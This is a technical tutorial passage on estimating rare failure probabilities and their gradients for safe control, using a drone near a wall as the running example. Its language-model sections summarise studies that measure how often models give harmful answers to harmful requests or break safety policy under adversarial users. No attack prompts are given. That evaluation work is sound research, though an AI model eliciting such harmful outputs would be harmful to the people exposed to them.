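Stopping the score at the failure removes the growth in this example because failures happen early, but it can't help with safe runs, which have no failure to stop at.

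### Subtracting a baseline

People who train agents by reinforcement learning often reduce the noise by subtracting a constant b, the baseline, from the outcome:

∇p = E[(I − b)·S]

Since the score averages to zero, the estimate is correct on average for any baseline b. Only the failed runs contribute when b = 0, and only the safe ones when b = 1, so the two estimators above differ only in their baseline.

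The variance is smallest when the baseline b equals E[I·S²]/E[S²], which is about 0.01 in the running example. This lowers the 44,000 runs by 1%. Using the risk itself as the baseline, a common choice, saves only 0.4%. Compared with the safe-run formula, the best baseline reduces the number of runs from 4.5 million to about 43,000, but it does so by giving each safe run a weight of 0.01 and each failed run a weight of 0.99 in absolute value, so it depends on failures again.

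A baseline that varies with the state can do much better. If we already know the risk at every state, we can weight the noise in each step by the change in risk over that step, and about 1,600 runs are enough. Even a safe run now contributes a good deal if it comes close to the boundary and recovers. But this method requires knowing the risk, and learning it by recording which runs fail requires failures.

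### Training policies on the probability of safety

In reinforcement learning the agent usually doesn't know the system's equations of motion, but the score-function method doesn't require them. The probability of a path is the product of the policy's probabilities of choosing each action and the system's probabilities of moving to each next state. Only the policy's probabilities depend on its parameters θ, so the score is the sum of ∇ log π(action | state) over the steps, where π is the policy's probability of the action. The agent can calculate this sum from its own choices.

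The policy has to choose its actions partly at random. If an action is normally distributed around a mean that the parameters control, the typical size of the score is inversely proportional to the standard deviation. A policy that explores less therefore has a noisier gradient estimate.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used this to derive what they believed was the first explicit formula for the gradient of the probability that a whole run stays safe. It multiplies the score by 1 if every state is safe and by 0 otherwise. The formula is the usual score-function identity applied to a yes-or-no outcome, and Chen and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that its proof is similar to those of earlier policy-gradient theorems.

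In the usual formula for rewards, an action gets credit only for the rewards that come after it. Here, each action's credit depends on the whole run, because a run is safe only if every step is safe.

A learner that uses this formula updates the safety part only after completely safe runs. To learn from failed runs as well, Chen and colleagues weight each step's score by the estimated probability of staying safe from then on, or by zero if the run has already failed. A run that fails at step 50 still contributes through its first 49 steps. This is an actor-critic method, with the policy as the actor and the estimate of future safety as the critic. Chen and colleagues prove that the sum of the weights varies less than before, but the proof leaves out the scores that the weights multiply. They describe the lower variance of the gradient itself as an intuition.

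Their first experiment is a navigation task with five obstacles, in which the policy has to be safe in 95% of runs. The critic is a simple curve that rises with the distance to the nearest obstacle and has two parameters to learn. After 250,000 training runs, both versions had settled at about 95% safe. The actor-critic version got there faster and varied less across five repetitions.

In the second experiment, a simulated spacecraft has to land without ever exceeding a speed limit. Chen and colleagues trained ten policies with each method and tested each policy on 200 landings. The version without a critic was safe in 93.3% of its landings. The third experiment uses two tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated environments. A simple robot (PointGoal1) or a car-like one (CarGoal1) has to reach a goal. The table shows the share of safe runs for the actor-critic version and two alternatives,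 one with no safety constraint and one with a limit on cumulative cost.

| Task | No constraint | Cumulative constraint | Safety probability, actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 84.3% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| PointGoal1 | 80.6% | 89.4% | 94.3% |
| CarGoal1 | 79.9% | 89.4% | 99.1% |

The extra safety didn't reduce reward relative to the cumulative constraint. On CarGoal1, the average return was 14.6 with the safety-probability constraint and 7.9 with the cumulative one. On PointGoal1, the returns were 6.8 and 5.6, a small difference given that each had a standard deviation of about 6.

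These results show that the gradient is good enough for training when 1% to 20% of runs fail. At those rates, a few hundred runs contain several failures, and usually dozens. The experiments don't test failures as rare as those in the running example, where the method would need the 4.5 million runs calculated above.

The critic wouldn't reduce that number much. When failures are rare, the estimated probability of staying safe is close to 1 at almost every step, so the gradient estimate is again nearly the sum of all the noise. Even with a perfect critic, getting the error down to 10% in the running example takes about 4.5 million runs. The reduction to 1,600 runs comes from subtracting the current state's safety probability from each weight, which Chen and colleagues' formula doesn't do.

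Another approach is to replace the risk with a different measure. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (Tamar, Chow and colleagues, 2015) derives score-function gradients for a family of measures that includes the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes. The formula for this measure multiplies the score by the cost minus a constant, which acts as a baseline. The measure is useful when costs vary in size. But if the only cost is a failure that counts as 1, and failures are rarer than α, the measure equals p/α. Its gradient is then the gradient of the risk divided by α, so estimating it takes just as many failures.

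### Bounding the gradient without seeing a failure

Sometimes it is enough to know that a parameter can't matter much. A standard inequality of the Cramér–Rao type limits the relative gradient using only the risk and the variance of the score:

|∇p|/p ≤ √((1 − p)/p) · √E[S²]

In the running example with a horizon of 10, the bound is about 63, while the true value is 6. For an event with a probability of one in a million, the bound would be more than 3,000. Dupuis and colleagues call it "rather useless" for rare events, because it grows as 1/√p while the relative gradient usually stays moderate.

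They derive a better one from Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a single parameter, the upper bound is

∇p/p ≤ the smallest value of (log E[exp(aS)] + log(1/p))/a over all a > 0

and the lower bound follows in the same way with −a in the exponential and a minus sign in front. The formula balances the rarity of the event against how often the score takes extreme values.

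In the running example the score is normal with variance T, so log E[exp(aS)] is a²T/2. The smallest value occurs at a = √(2·log(1/p)/T), and the bound becomes

|∇p|/p ≤ √(2T·log(1/p))

With T = 10 this is 11, less than twice the true value. At one in a million it is still only 17.

Calculating the bound doesn't require simulating the failure. One calculation covers every event with a probability of at least p, so engineers can use it to set aside unimportant parameters before simulating the others. Covering so many events also makes the bound looser for any particular one. In the running example, an event that has the same probability as failure but is defined by the total noise over all 10 units of time has a relative gradient of 9.8, close to the limit of 11. Failure itself depends only on the noise up to the moment it occurs, and its relative gradient is smaller.

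The bound also works together with the rule of three. After a hundred runs without a failure, which limit the risk to 3%, we can be 95% confident that the gradient with respect to the drift speed is at most

0.03 · √(20·log(1/0.03)) ≈ 0.25

in size. This comes entirely from safe runs and a known noise model. It is 17 times the true value, however, and it applies equally in both directions, so it doesn't reveal whether a faster drift makes the drone safer.

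## Sampling failures on purpose: importance sampling and its relatives

Counting failures and averaging their scores both take about a hundred failures to reach a 10% error. Importance sampling collects those failures in fewer runs by simulating an altered system that fails often, then weighting each run to correct for the alteration. If the altered system produces a certain path a hundred times as often as the real one, that path gets a weight of 1/100.

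Let P be the probability of a path in the real system and Q its probability in the altered one. The weight is w = P/Q, and the risk is

p = E_Q[w·I]

where I is again 1 for a failed run and 0 for a safe one, and the average is over runs of the altered system. The formula holds for any altered system that can produce every failing path, but the noise depends heavily on which one we choose. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that more failures don't automatically mean a better estimate. If the weights vary too much, the result can be worse than plain counting.

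### Reversing the drift

In the running example, suppose we simulate a drone that the controller pushes towards the wall at speed λ instead of away from it, with the same gusts. For one step of length h and displacement ΔX, the ratio of the two densities is

exp(−(ΔX − λh)²/(2h)) / exp(−(ΔX + λh)²/(2h)) = exp(2λ·ΔX)

The weight of a path is the product of these ratios, so it depends only on the total displacement. Every failed run has moved from x to 0 and therefore has weight exp(−2λx), which is 0.00248 for λ = 1 and x = 3. With the drift reversed, every run eventually fails, so every run returns exactly this value. The estimate has zero variance, and one run is enough to compute it.

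With a horizon of 10, about 0.5% of the reversed runs don't reach the wall in time and count as zero. A single run then has a relative error of about 7%, while plain counting needs 40,000 runs to get to 10%. Checking the boundary only at the end of each step still biases the estimate, because the runs end slightly beyond the wall, which makes their weights too small.

Budhiraja, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Minimization of a Class of Rare Event Probabilities and Buffer Probabilities*, credit Siegmund with introducing this style of importance sampling, which he used to estimate the error probabilities of a statistical test that takes its data one observation at a time. The method multiplies the density of each step by an exponential function of the step and rescales the result. For normal noise, this just shifts the mean.

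To reverse the drift, we need to know the density of every step in the real system so that we can calculate the weights. We also need a simulator whose drift we can change, since nobody can reverse a real drone's gusts and controller and still know the weights. Finally, we need to know which drift to choose.

The perfect altered system is the real one restricted to the runs that fail. For a system with noise σ, this restriction adds a drift of σ² times the derivative of log p with respect to the state. In the running example that derivative is −2λ everywhere, which turns a drift of λ into −λ. So perfect importance sampling requires knowing this derivative at every state the run visits, and someone who knew it wouldn't need the simulation.

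In practice people use an approximation, and a moderately wrong drift still works well. With an unlimited horizon and a push of μ towards the wall, the relative variance of a single run is

exp(x·(2λ − μ − √(2λ² − μ²))) − 1

Getting the error down to 10% takes 70 runs with a push of 0.5 and 17 with a push of 1.2. But it takes about 230 with a push of 1.4, and above √2 the variance is infinite. Pushing too hard produces failures that arrive too early. With μ = 2, only 0.3% of the simulated runs take longer than 4 units of time to reach the wall, while 21% of the real failures do. A batch of a hundred runs usually contains none of these slow failures, so the estimate is usually too low.

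### Gradients from reweighted runs

To estimate a policy gradient, multiply each weighted outcome by the score:

∇p = E_Q[w·I·S]

In the running example, a reversed run that reaches the wall at time τ has the same score as before, −(x + λτ), and contributes −exp(−2λx)·(x + λτ) to the estimate. Only τ varies from run to run. At x = 3 the relative spread is √3/6, or 29%, so 9 runs are enough for a 10% error, compared with 44,000 for the unweighted estimate.

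The state gradient is even easier to estimate. Under the reversed drift, every run fails wherever it starts, so changing the starting point x no longer changes whether a run fails. The weight exp(−2λx) is smooth in x, and differentiating it gives the exact gradient, −2λ·exp(−2λx), from one run.

Bai, He and colleagues (2022), in *Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Gradient Estimation*, prove a version of this for a wider class of problems. The random inputs must be normally distributed, and the failure set must consist of pieces with flat sides. Their method centres a normal distribution with the original spread on the most likely failing point in each piece, then samples from an equal mix of these distributions. They show that if this mix is efficient for the probability, it is also efficient for the gradient, in the sense that the mean square of a single weighted run, divided by p², doesn't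 grow exponentially as the failure becomes rarer.

The guarantee bounds the error divided by the probability, so it is of little use when the gradient is close to zero because positive and negative contributions cancel. It also covers only a narrow class of problems. The running example is in this class because the drone's position at each step is a linear function of the gusts, but a drone whose controller responds nonlinearly to its position generally isn't.

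Their first test has two normal inputs and estimates an average over a failure set, together with its derivative. At a threshold where the probability of failure is roughly one in 600, importance sampling reduced the variance of both estimates by a factor of about 200. When they raised the threshold from 4 to 11, the relative variance of the gradient rose from 18 to about 760,000 with plain sampling and from 2.2 to 5.2 with importance sampling. In a second test, which used the score, it rose from 82 to 19 million with plain sampling and from 5 to 79 with importance sampling. For a financial option whose payoff the theorem doesn't cover, importance sampling reduced the variance by a factor of about 100 for the price and 30 for its gradient.

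Following such a gradient changes the policy, and with it the best sampling distribution. In the running example, a sampler built for a drift speed of 1.5 pushes at 1.5 towards the wall. If training lowers the drift speed to 1, that sampler has infinite variance. Lam and Meesena call this the "curse of circularity", because optimising well requires a good sampler, and designing one requires knowing where the optimiser will end up. Earlier work deals with this by redesigning the sampler at every step, as if the current policy were the final one.

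They show that this isn't enough, because the size of the gradient varies so much between policies. A step size that suits the safe region makes the first step from a risky start far too long, while one small enough for that start makes hardly any progress later. Their remedy, a "safe start", is to begin with a decision that is roughly no riskier than the optimum and approach the optimum from there.

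The example uses gradient descent to find a level that a standard normal number very rarely exceeds. A run succeeded if it was within 0.1 of the right level after 2,000 steps. Runs that started below that level failed with every step size unless they started very close to it. With a start at 0 and a step size of 0.0001, the estimate jumped to about 5.4, and each later step could lower it by only about 0.0001. Runs that started above the level succeeded with a well-chosen step size, but even then, gradient descent without a variance-reduction method such as importance sampling needed 10,000 times as many samples per step to be equally stable.

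Lam and Meesena's guarantee assumes that the objective is convex, which is rarely true when the policy is a neural network. It also assumes an efficient gradient estimator. They note that a sampler that estimates the probability efficiently may not do the same for the gradient, so this has to be checked case by case.

### Splitting the path to failure into stages

Splitting leaves the system as it is and breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. To hit a wall 3 metres away, the drone must first come within 2 metres of it, then within 1 metre, and then cover the last metre. In the running example each stage has probability exp(−2), or 0.135, and

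p = 0.135 × 0.135 × 0.135 = 0.00248

The simulation starts N runs at 3 metres and records the share that reach 2 metres. It copies the successful runs until there are N again, continues them with fresh noise, and repeats this at each stage. The relative variances of the stages add up to about 19/N, so a 10% error takes about 1,900 runs per stage, or 5,750 in total. At 6 metres there are twice as many stages and each needs twice as many runs, which makes 23,000 runs in total, compared with 16 million for counting.

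This needs no weights and no density for the noise, but it requires a measure of how close a run is to failure and a simulator that can copy a run partway through, which is impossible with a real drone in flight. Engineers usually call the version for general random inputs "subset simulation."

Splitting also gives gradients. Since the risk is a product, its relative gradient is the sum of the relative gradients of the stages:

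∇p/p = ∇p₁/p₁ + ∇p₂/p₂ + ∇p₃/p₃

For the drift speed, each term is the average score of the runs that complete the stage, which is −2 here, and the sum is −6, as it should be. The 5,750 runs that give the risk to within 10% give the policy gradient almost as accurately. In more complicated systems, runs enter a stage in different states, and the policy affects which ones. Each run then has to carry the score of its whole history, including the part it shares with the run it was copied from. (Au and Cao's method is another route.)

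The state gradient needs even less. The starting distance affects only the first stage, so

∂p/∂x = (∂p₁/∂x) · p₂p₃

and the only derivative to estimate is that of an event with a probability of 0.135. The rest of the risk enters as a plain number.

In practice, it is hard to measure how close a case is to failure. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns a measure from labelled examples, scoring each case by how near it lies to known failures in a neural network's internal representation. On a classifier of handwritten digits, its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of conventional subset simulation. *SCARCE* also estimates how often users would get a language model to break its safety policy when at least one user in a thousand is adversarial. These estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about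 28%, so the real accuracy is unknown. The method needs labelled failures to learn the measure and, for the language model, to correct the final estimate.

### Missing a way to fail

Suppose there is a second wall, also 3 metres away, to the side of the drone. The controller pushes the drone away from it at the same speed, and the sideways gusts are independent. The risk of hitting either wall is then 0.00495. Someone who doesn't realise the second wall matters reverses only the drift away from the first. In 88% of batches of a hundred runs, every run hits the first wall first and has a weight of 0.00248. In those batches, the estimate is half the true risk, and its estimated error is zero because all the weights are equal. With an unlimited horizon, the estimator's true variance is infinite.

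The missing half comes from runs in which the drone moves away from the first wall and hits the second. Plain counting would treat both walls alike, but reversing the first drift makes these runs far rarer than in the real system, and they typically carry weights in the hundreds.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of noise. If the altered system fails with probability r, the relative variance of a single run is

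(1 − r)/r + D/r

where D measures how unevenly the altered system covers the different ways of failing, compared with the real one. Raising r is easy to check, since it only takes counting failures. D is hard to check because the paths that contribute most to it are the ones the altered system hardly ever produces. Equal weights in a batch show that the sampler covers the observed failures evenly and give no assurance about the others.

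If we know about both walls, we can fix this by choosing one of the two drifts at random for each run, reversing it, and using the density of the mixture in the weight. A failed run's weight is then almost always close to 0.00496 and never above it. Bai and colleagues' sampler follows the same principle, with one distribution for each piece of the failure set.

For a system too complicated to analyse, Arief and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the failure probability. They train a classifier to enclose the whole failure set, design the sampler for that larger set, and estimate its probability. A poor classifier makes the bound loose, but the bound is still correct if the classifier never marks a failing case as safe. They can ensure this only for failure sets in which a failing case stays a failure when any of its inputs becomes more extreme.

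### Leaving out the safe stretches

In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) learned a sampling distribution by training the simulated vehicles around the car under test to make dangerous manoeuvres at the right moments. They used weights to correct for the extra danger. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because few moments are informative: a car in ordinary traffic spends nearly all its time in situations where nothing dangerous could happen in the next few seconds. They therefore removed these uncritical states from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They reported that testing became 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

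The running example supports their premise. A gust's effect on the risk is proportional to the state gradient, which is about 400 times smaller at 6 metres from the wall than at 3. But gusts at 6 metres add just as much noise to the score, so leaving them out removes noise and introduces little bias.

But this only shows that safe stretches carry little information about whether a particular run will fail. They also show how fast the controller pushes the drone and how strong the gusts are. Methods that use short safe samples combine that information with the rule that the risk now equals the average risk a moment later. A stretch at 6 metres is as useful for this purpose as one at half a metre, provided the drone moves the same way in both places. If the air behaves differently close to the wall, samples must also come from there, and the critical states matter again.

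### Rare outputs of language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so it can give a harmful answer to a question that it almost always refuses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. When they always took the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

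To estimate these probabilities, they sampled answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then reweighted those answers. The estimates broadly matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. But at a probability of one in ten thousand, 10,000 plain samples contain only one harmful answer on average, which is too few to confirm that the estimate is accurate. The method also requires access to the model's internals and another model to classify answers as harmful.

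Angell and colleagues also had each request reworded 25 times and found that harmless-looking changes could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. They compared separate estimates and didn't estimate a gradient.

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, with probabilities down to one in a billion, on two smaller models. Most of their 319 events were the appearance of a chosen token, so they could calculate reliable reference values. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event often while staying close to the original, and reweighted its outputs. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in texts of 50 tokens, about 1,100 samples were enough to put 95% of the estimates within a factor of ten of the true value. Plain counting would have taken 92 million samples. Even with the training of the copy included, the saving was more than 800-fold.

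For events that require three chosen tokens in any order, the method saved much less computation. Estimating the probability of the rarest of these, about 4 in a million, took 11 times less computation than counting. For the most common, at 0.7%, it took about 150 times more, because training the copy required far more computation than counting. This study, like the one by Angell and colleagues, estimates only probabilities, not their gradients. The formula with the score would apply to language models too, but neither study tests it.

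Yang and colleagues obtained their reference values from the original model, mostly using texts in which the chosen token never appeared. At each position, a language model calculates the probability of every possible next token. Adding up the chosen token's probabilities along a text, stopping if the token appears, gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that it appears. Even for the rarest events in texts of 50 tokens, the relative error was 0.74%.

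This works so well because a token can turn up after almost any text. It gave less precise values for the events with three tokens, since the other tokens have to appear first. It would hardly help in the running example, because a drone 3 metres from the wall has practically no chance of hitting it within the next 0.01 units of time. The one-step probabilities become noticeable only in the rare runs that have already come close to the wall.

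## What short, failure-free samples can supply and what must be known besides

In 0.01 units of time, a gust typically moves the drone by 0.1 metres. From 3 metres away, that is far too little to hit the wall, but it changes the risk of a crash, which is higher at 2.9 metres than at 3.1. Methods built on short, safe samples use these changes in risk, so none of the samples has to include a failure. But the samples alone don't determine the risk, because they contain no information about where failure occurs.

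### The risk now is the average risk a moment later

Suppose the drone starts at x and flies for a short time h, which takes it to X_h. The noise has no memory, so from there its chance of ever failing is p(X_h). Averaging over all the places it may reach gives the one-step identity:

p(x) = E[p(X_h)]

A drone that hits the wall during the step counts as having a risk of 1. With a finite horizon T, the step also shortens the remaining time by h, so the identity becomes p(x, T) = E[p(X_h, T − h)].

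This balance led to p(x) = exp(−2λx) in the running example. For example, if λ = 1, h = 0.01 and the gust is simplified to 0.1 metres in either direction with equal probability, a drone at 3 metres moves to either 3.11 or 2.91 metres. The risks there are 0.001989 and 0.002968. Their average is 0.002478, and the risk at 3 metres is 0.002479. Without gusts, the controller would lower the risk by 2% by moving the drone 0.01 metres further from the wall. But a gust towards the wall raises the risk by more than an equal gust away from it lowers it, which offsets the 2% reduction.

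Strahan, Finkel and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting rare events using neural networks and short-trajectory data*, illustrate the identity with the chance that a moderate storm grows into an intense hurricane before it dies down. They note that the identity is exact for a step of any length, even one much shorter than the time a storm takes to grow or fade.

A coarser version of the running example shows how short samples can then replace long ones. Watch each flight only until the drone has moved one metre in either direction. With λ = 1, it moves towards the wall in 11.92% of cases and away from it in 88.08%. If p_k is the risk at k metres, then

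p_k = 0.1192·p_{k−1} + 0.8808·p_{k+1}

If the risk is 1 at the wall and falls to 0 far away, the only solution is p_k = (0.1192/0.8808)^k, which gives p₃ = 0.00248. The probability of a failure that happens in one run out of 403 can therefore be calculated from the frequency of a move that happens about one time in eight. Estimating p₃ to within 10% this way takes about 8,600 moves, or 6,500 units of flying time. None of these moves has to be near the wall, as long as the drone moves in the same way everywhere.

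### The risk equation

As the step shrinks, the identity turns into a differential equation. Expand the risk after the step around x:

p(X_h) = p(x) + p′(x)·(λh + ΔW) + ½p″(x)·(λh + ΔW)² + …

Here ΔW is the noise during the step, with mean zero and variance h. On average, the second term is λh·p′(x) and the third is ½h·p″(x), apart from amounts proportional to h² or smaller. The average of the left side is p(x), so these two terms must cancel:

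λp′ + ½p″ = 0

For the general system with a limited horizon, the same steps give the risk equation:

∂p/∂T = (f + gU)·∇p + ½ tr(σσᵀ∇²p)

where ∇p is the vector of first derivatives with respect to the state, ∇²p is the matrix of second derivatives, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term on the right is the effect of the average motion on the risk. The second is the effect of the noise, which depends on how the risk curves.

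Safe samples can supply the coefficients of this equation. The average displacement per unit of time gives the drift f + gU, and the scatter around that average gives the noise σ.

In the running example, the solutions of the equation are

p(x) = A + B·exp(−2λx)

for any constants A and B. The samples determine λ, and with it the shape of the curve, but leave A and B open. To fix them we need boundary conditions. The risk is 1 at the wall, so A + B = 1, and it fades to 0 far from the wall, so A = 0. With a limited horizon, the requirement far from the wall gives way to one about time: when no time remains, a drone inside the safe set has a risk of 0.

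Wang and colleagues prove that the risk satisfies this equation with these conditions, and show that three other probabilities satisfy it with different conditions. One is the chance of staying safe, which is 0 at the boundary and, when no time remains, 1 inside the safe set. The other two concern systems that start outside the safe set, such as the chance of getting back into it in time. The system moves the same way in all four cases, so you can't tell from data about its motion which of the four probabilities someone wants.

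### Zero risk fits every safe sample

Suppose an engineer has many short, safe flights and looks for a risk function that satisfies the one-step identity on these data. The function p = 0 satisfies it, because the predicted risk is 0 at the start of every flight and the average predicted risk at the end is also 0. It also satisfies the condition that the risk is 0 when no time remains. Only the condition that the risk is 1 at the wall rules it out, and the data can't supply that condition because none of the flights reaches the wall.

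A predicted risk of zero everywhere fits the data even better than the true risk does. It matches every flight exactly, while the true risk matches only on average, because each gust moves the drone to a place with a slightly different risk. The obvious fitting method minimises the average squared difference between the predicted risks at the start and end of each flight. Gusts make these differences larger where the risk curve is steep, so the method favours curves that are too flat.

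Adding the boundary conditions doesn't fix this. Suppose flights of length 0.01 start evenly spread between 0 and 10 metres, and the risk must be 1 at the wall and 0 at 10 metres. The function with the smallest average squared difference is then almost exactly a straight line between these two points. It puts the risk at 3 metres at about 0.7, and its average squared difference is a tenth of the true curve's.

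Strahan and colleagues avoid the problem by simulating at least two independent continuations from each starting state. They calculate the difference between predicted risks separately for each and multiply the two. Independent noise averages out of the product, and what remains is the square of the average difference, which is zero for the true risk. Like splitting, this works only with a simulator. (Temporal-difference learning solves the problem in another way.)

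Their training objective has a separate term for the boundary condition, with a weight they set by trial and error. If that weight were zero, a network that predicts zero everywhere would be a perfect solution.

A zero can also come from discarding failures. If an engineer records flights from all distances but keeps only those that never fail, the kept flights have had favourable gusts near the wall. At a distance where the true risk is p, their average speed away from the wall is

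λ(1 + p)/(1 − p)

With λ = 1, this is 1.005 at 3 metres, which is harmless, but 1.3 at 1 metre and 10 at 0.1 metres. A model that exactly reproduces these speeds describes a drone that never reaches the wall, so the risk equation gives zero risk everywhere inside the safe set. Safe samples are therefore useful when they are too short, or start too far away, for a failure to be likely. Keeping only the samples that turned out to be safe, however, introduces a bias.

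Adding some correct values of the risk from one region doesn't help. Wang and colleagues prove that a neural network constrained only by data can fit the risk closely in part of the state space and still be wrong by any amount elsewhere.

### The gradient from one short step

The short step also gives the state gradient. Over a short time, the risk changes by roughly its slope times the displacement due to noise, or p′(x)·σΔW. Multiply this by ΔW and take the average. Since ΔW² averages h, the result is p′(x)·σh, and therefore

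p′(x) ≈ E[(p(X_h) − p(x))·ΔW] / (σh)

In the running example, the formula is exact for any step too short for the drone to reach the wall. The subtracted term contributes nothing to the average, because ΔW averages zero. For the other term, the properties of the normal distribution give

E[exp(−2λΔW)·ΔW] = −2λh·exp(2λ²h)

and multiplying by exp(−2λx − 2λ²h), which accounts for the start and the drift, leaves −2λh·exp(−2λx). Dividing by h gives −2λ·exp(−2λx), the true gradient.

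According to Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Bismut Formula and Gradient Estimates for Dirichlet Semigroups*, Bismut first established a formula of this kind, for the spread of heat on curved spaces. Elworthy and Li (2019), in *Formulae for the derivatives of heat semigroups*, a paper first published in 1994, give a short proof for general stochastic differential equations. Their formula covers the average of any smooth, bounded function F of the state at time T:

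∂E[F(X_T)]/∂x = E[F(X_T) · (1/T)∫ (v/σ) dW]

where v is the rate at which the state along the path moves when the starting point moves. In the running example, nearby paths stay parallel and v is always 1, which is why the short-step formula is exact there.

*Applications of Malliavin calculus to Monte Carlo methods in finance* (Fournié, Lasry and Lebuchoux, 1999) applied such formulas to the sensitivities of option prices, including options with discontinuous payoffs. *Differentiability of SDEs with drifts of super-linear growth* (2018) credits this line of work with removing the requirement that F be continuous. The usual argument, which *A probabilistic score estimation using the Bismut--Elworthy--Li formula* (2026) follows, proves the formula for smooth functions and then extends it by taking limits.

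The weight 1/T spreads the noise evenly over the whole period, but *The Bismut-Elworthy-Li formula for jump-diffusions and applications to Monte Carlo pricing* shows that any fixed weighting that adds up to one also works. If all the weight is on the first step and F is the risk after that step, the result is the short-step formula without the subtraction.

A failure boundary complicates the long version of the formula, because a path may hit the boundary before the formula has used all its weight. Wang and Zhao prove a version that always uses up the weight before the path hits the boundary. For the probability of staying safe, the average involves only safe runs, but those runs must last the whole horizon, and the estimate is as noisy as the one from the safe-run score. In the running example with a horizon of 10, a 10% error takes roughly 400,000 runs when the weight is spread about evenly.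 In the short-step formula, the path rarely gets near the boundary, and the known value p(X_h) accounts for everything that happens later.

### Why the subtraction matters

Without the subtraction, the average is the same, but dividing by the small h makes the samples noisy again. Each sample is roughly p(x)·ΔW/(σh). Since the noise ΔW has a typical size of √h, the sample has a typical size of p(x)/(σ√h), which grows without limit as h shrinks. With the subtraction, the change in risk replaces p(x). That change is also proportional to √h, so h cancels. The variance of a single sample is then about twice the square of the gradient, and reaching a relative error of 10% takes 2/0.1² = 200 samples.

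The table gives the exact figures for the running example with λ = 1.

| Step h | Samples for a 10% error, with subtraction | Without subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 220 | 2,900 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 25,000 |
| 0.0001 | 200 | 250,000 |

These numbers don't depend on the distance from the wall. Moving the drone from 3 to 10 metres away multiplies the risk and all its changes by the same tiny factor, which cancels in the relative error. Even when the risk is two in a billion, 200 samples of length 0.001 are enough, a total of 0.2 units of flying time.

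Alanko and Avellaneda (2012), in *Reducing variance in the numerical solution of BSDEs*, proposed this subtraction for a class of equations used in finance. They tested it on a bell-shaped curve whose slope at the chosen point is −0.196, with a step of 0.001 and 100,000 samples per estimate. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.099 without the subtraction and 0.0009 with it.

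They also priced an option worth 11.20. Without the subtraction, one standard method gave 10.98 with a time step of 1/10 and 32.53 with a step of 1/80, and it diverged at steps of 1/160 and below. With the subtraction, it stayed between 11.18 and 11.27 for all steps of 1/40 or less. *A numerical algorithm for fully nonlinear HJB equations* (2013) describes the same dilemma. A step of 1/8 was too large and gave prices well below the true price, but shrinking the step makes the variance grow without limit unless the number of simulations grows too.

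*Malliavin Greeks without Malliavin calculus* (Chen and Glasserman, 2007) instead calculates a separate gradient estimate from the noise in each step of the path and averages the estimates. This gives the long formula again, with its even weights. It requires simulating the whole path, so it doesn't suit methods that have only short samples.

A small number of samples is enough only if the risk is already known at x and at the places the drone may reach. If the known values are all too high by the same percentage, the estimated gradient is too high by that percentage as well. Errors that vary from place to place distort the gradient more. Suppose the values are 5% too low at 2.9 metres and 5% too high at 3.1. The true risk falls by about a third over that distance, but the errors make the fall look smaller, so the estimated gradient is about 25% too small.

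The difficult part is finding the nearby risks from safe data and the boundary condition. Once they are known accurately, the gradient is easy to estimate. Dividing by the measured average of ΔW² instead of h removes most of the remaining noise and reduces the number of samples needed from 200 to ten or twenty at h = 0.01. If the risk can be looked up at any point, a finite difference also works, because the values no longer contain sampling noise.

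We can use the formula without knowing the drift. The average change in risk over a step is zero, so adding a constant to ΔW doesn't change the result, and we can replace the noise with the drone's measured displacement divided by σ. However, there must be noise in every direction for which we want a derivative. If gusts change a drone's velocity but don't directly change its position, a single step gives only the derivative of the risk with respect to velocity. That may be enough for a controller whose motors act in the same way as the gusts.

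### Estimating the drift and solving the equation

The most direct way to get the risk from safe data is to estimate the coefficients of the risk equation, then solve the equation with the boundary conditions. In the running example, this means estimating λ and substituting it into exp(−2λx).

We can estimate the drift λ by dividing the total distance the drone moves away from the wall by the total flying time S. Over that time, noise typically adds up to about √S, so the error in the estimate is about 1/√S. This error is the same whether the time comes from one long flight or thousands of short ones, and however often we record the position.

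A small error δ in the drift changes the logarithm of the risk by 2xδ, so the relative error of the estimated risk is about 2x/√S. Setting this to 10% at x = 3 gives

S = (6/0.1)² = 3,600

For the state gradient, −2λ·exp(−2λx), a drift estimate that is too high makes the exponential too small but the factor 2λ too large. These errors partly cancel, which reduces the 6 to a 5 and S to 2,500. The policy gradient, −2x·exp(−2λx), requires an S of 3,600, the same as the risk. Estimating the risk alone by counting failures takes 40,000 runs of 10 time units each, or 400,000 time units in total.

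The drift method's advantage over counting grows as failures become rarer. At 6 metres, the drift method takes 14,400 units of time, while counting with a horizon of 20 takes about 330 million. In general, the flying time the drift method needs for a given relative error grows with the square of log(1/p), while the number of runs counting needs grows with 1/p.

The flights can also be very safe. If the 3,600 units of time consist of one-unit flights that all start 6 metres from the wall, the chance that any of them hits the wall is about one in a hundred million.

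So far we have assumed that the size of the noise is known. It is easier to estimate than the drift because the accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of recorded steps, not on the flying time. With n steps, the relative error of σ² is √(2/n). To estimate the risk at x = 3 to within 10%, σ² has to be accurate to one part in 60, which takes 7,200 steps, or 72 units of flying time at 0.01 units per step.

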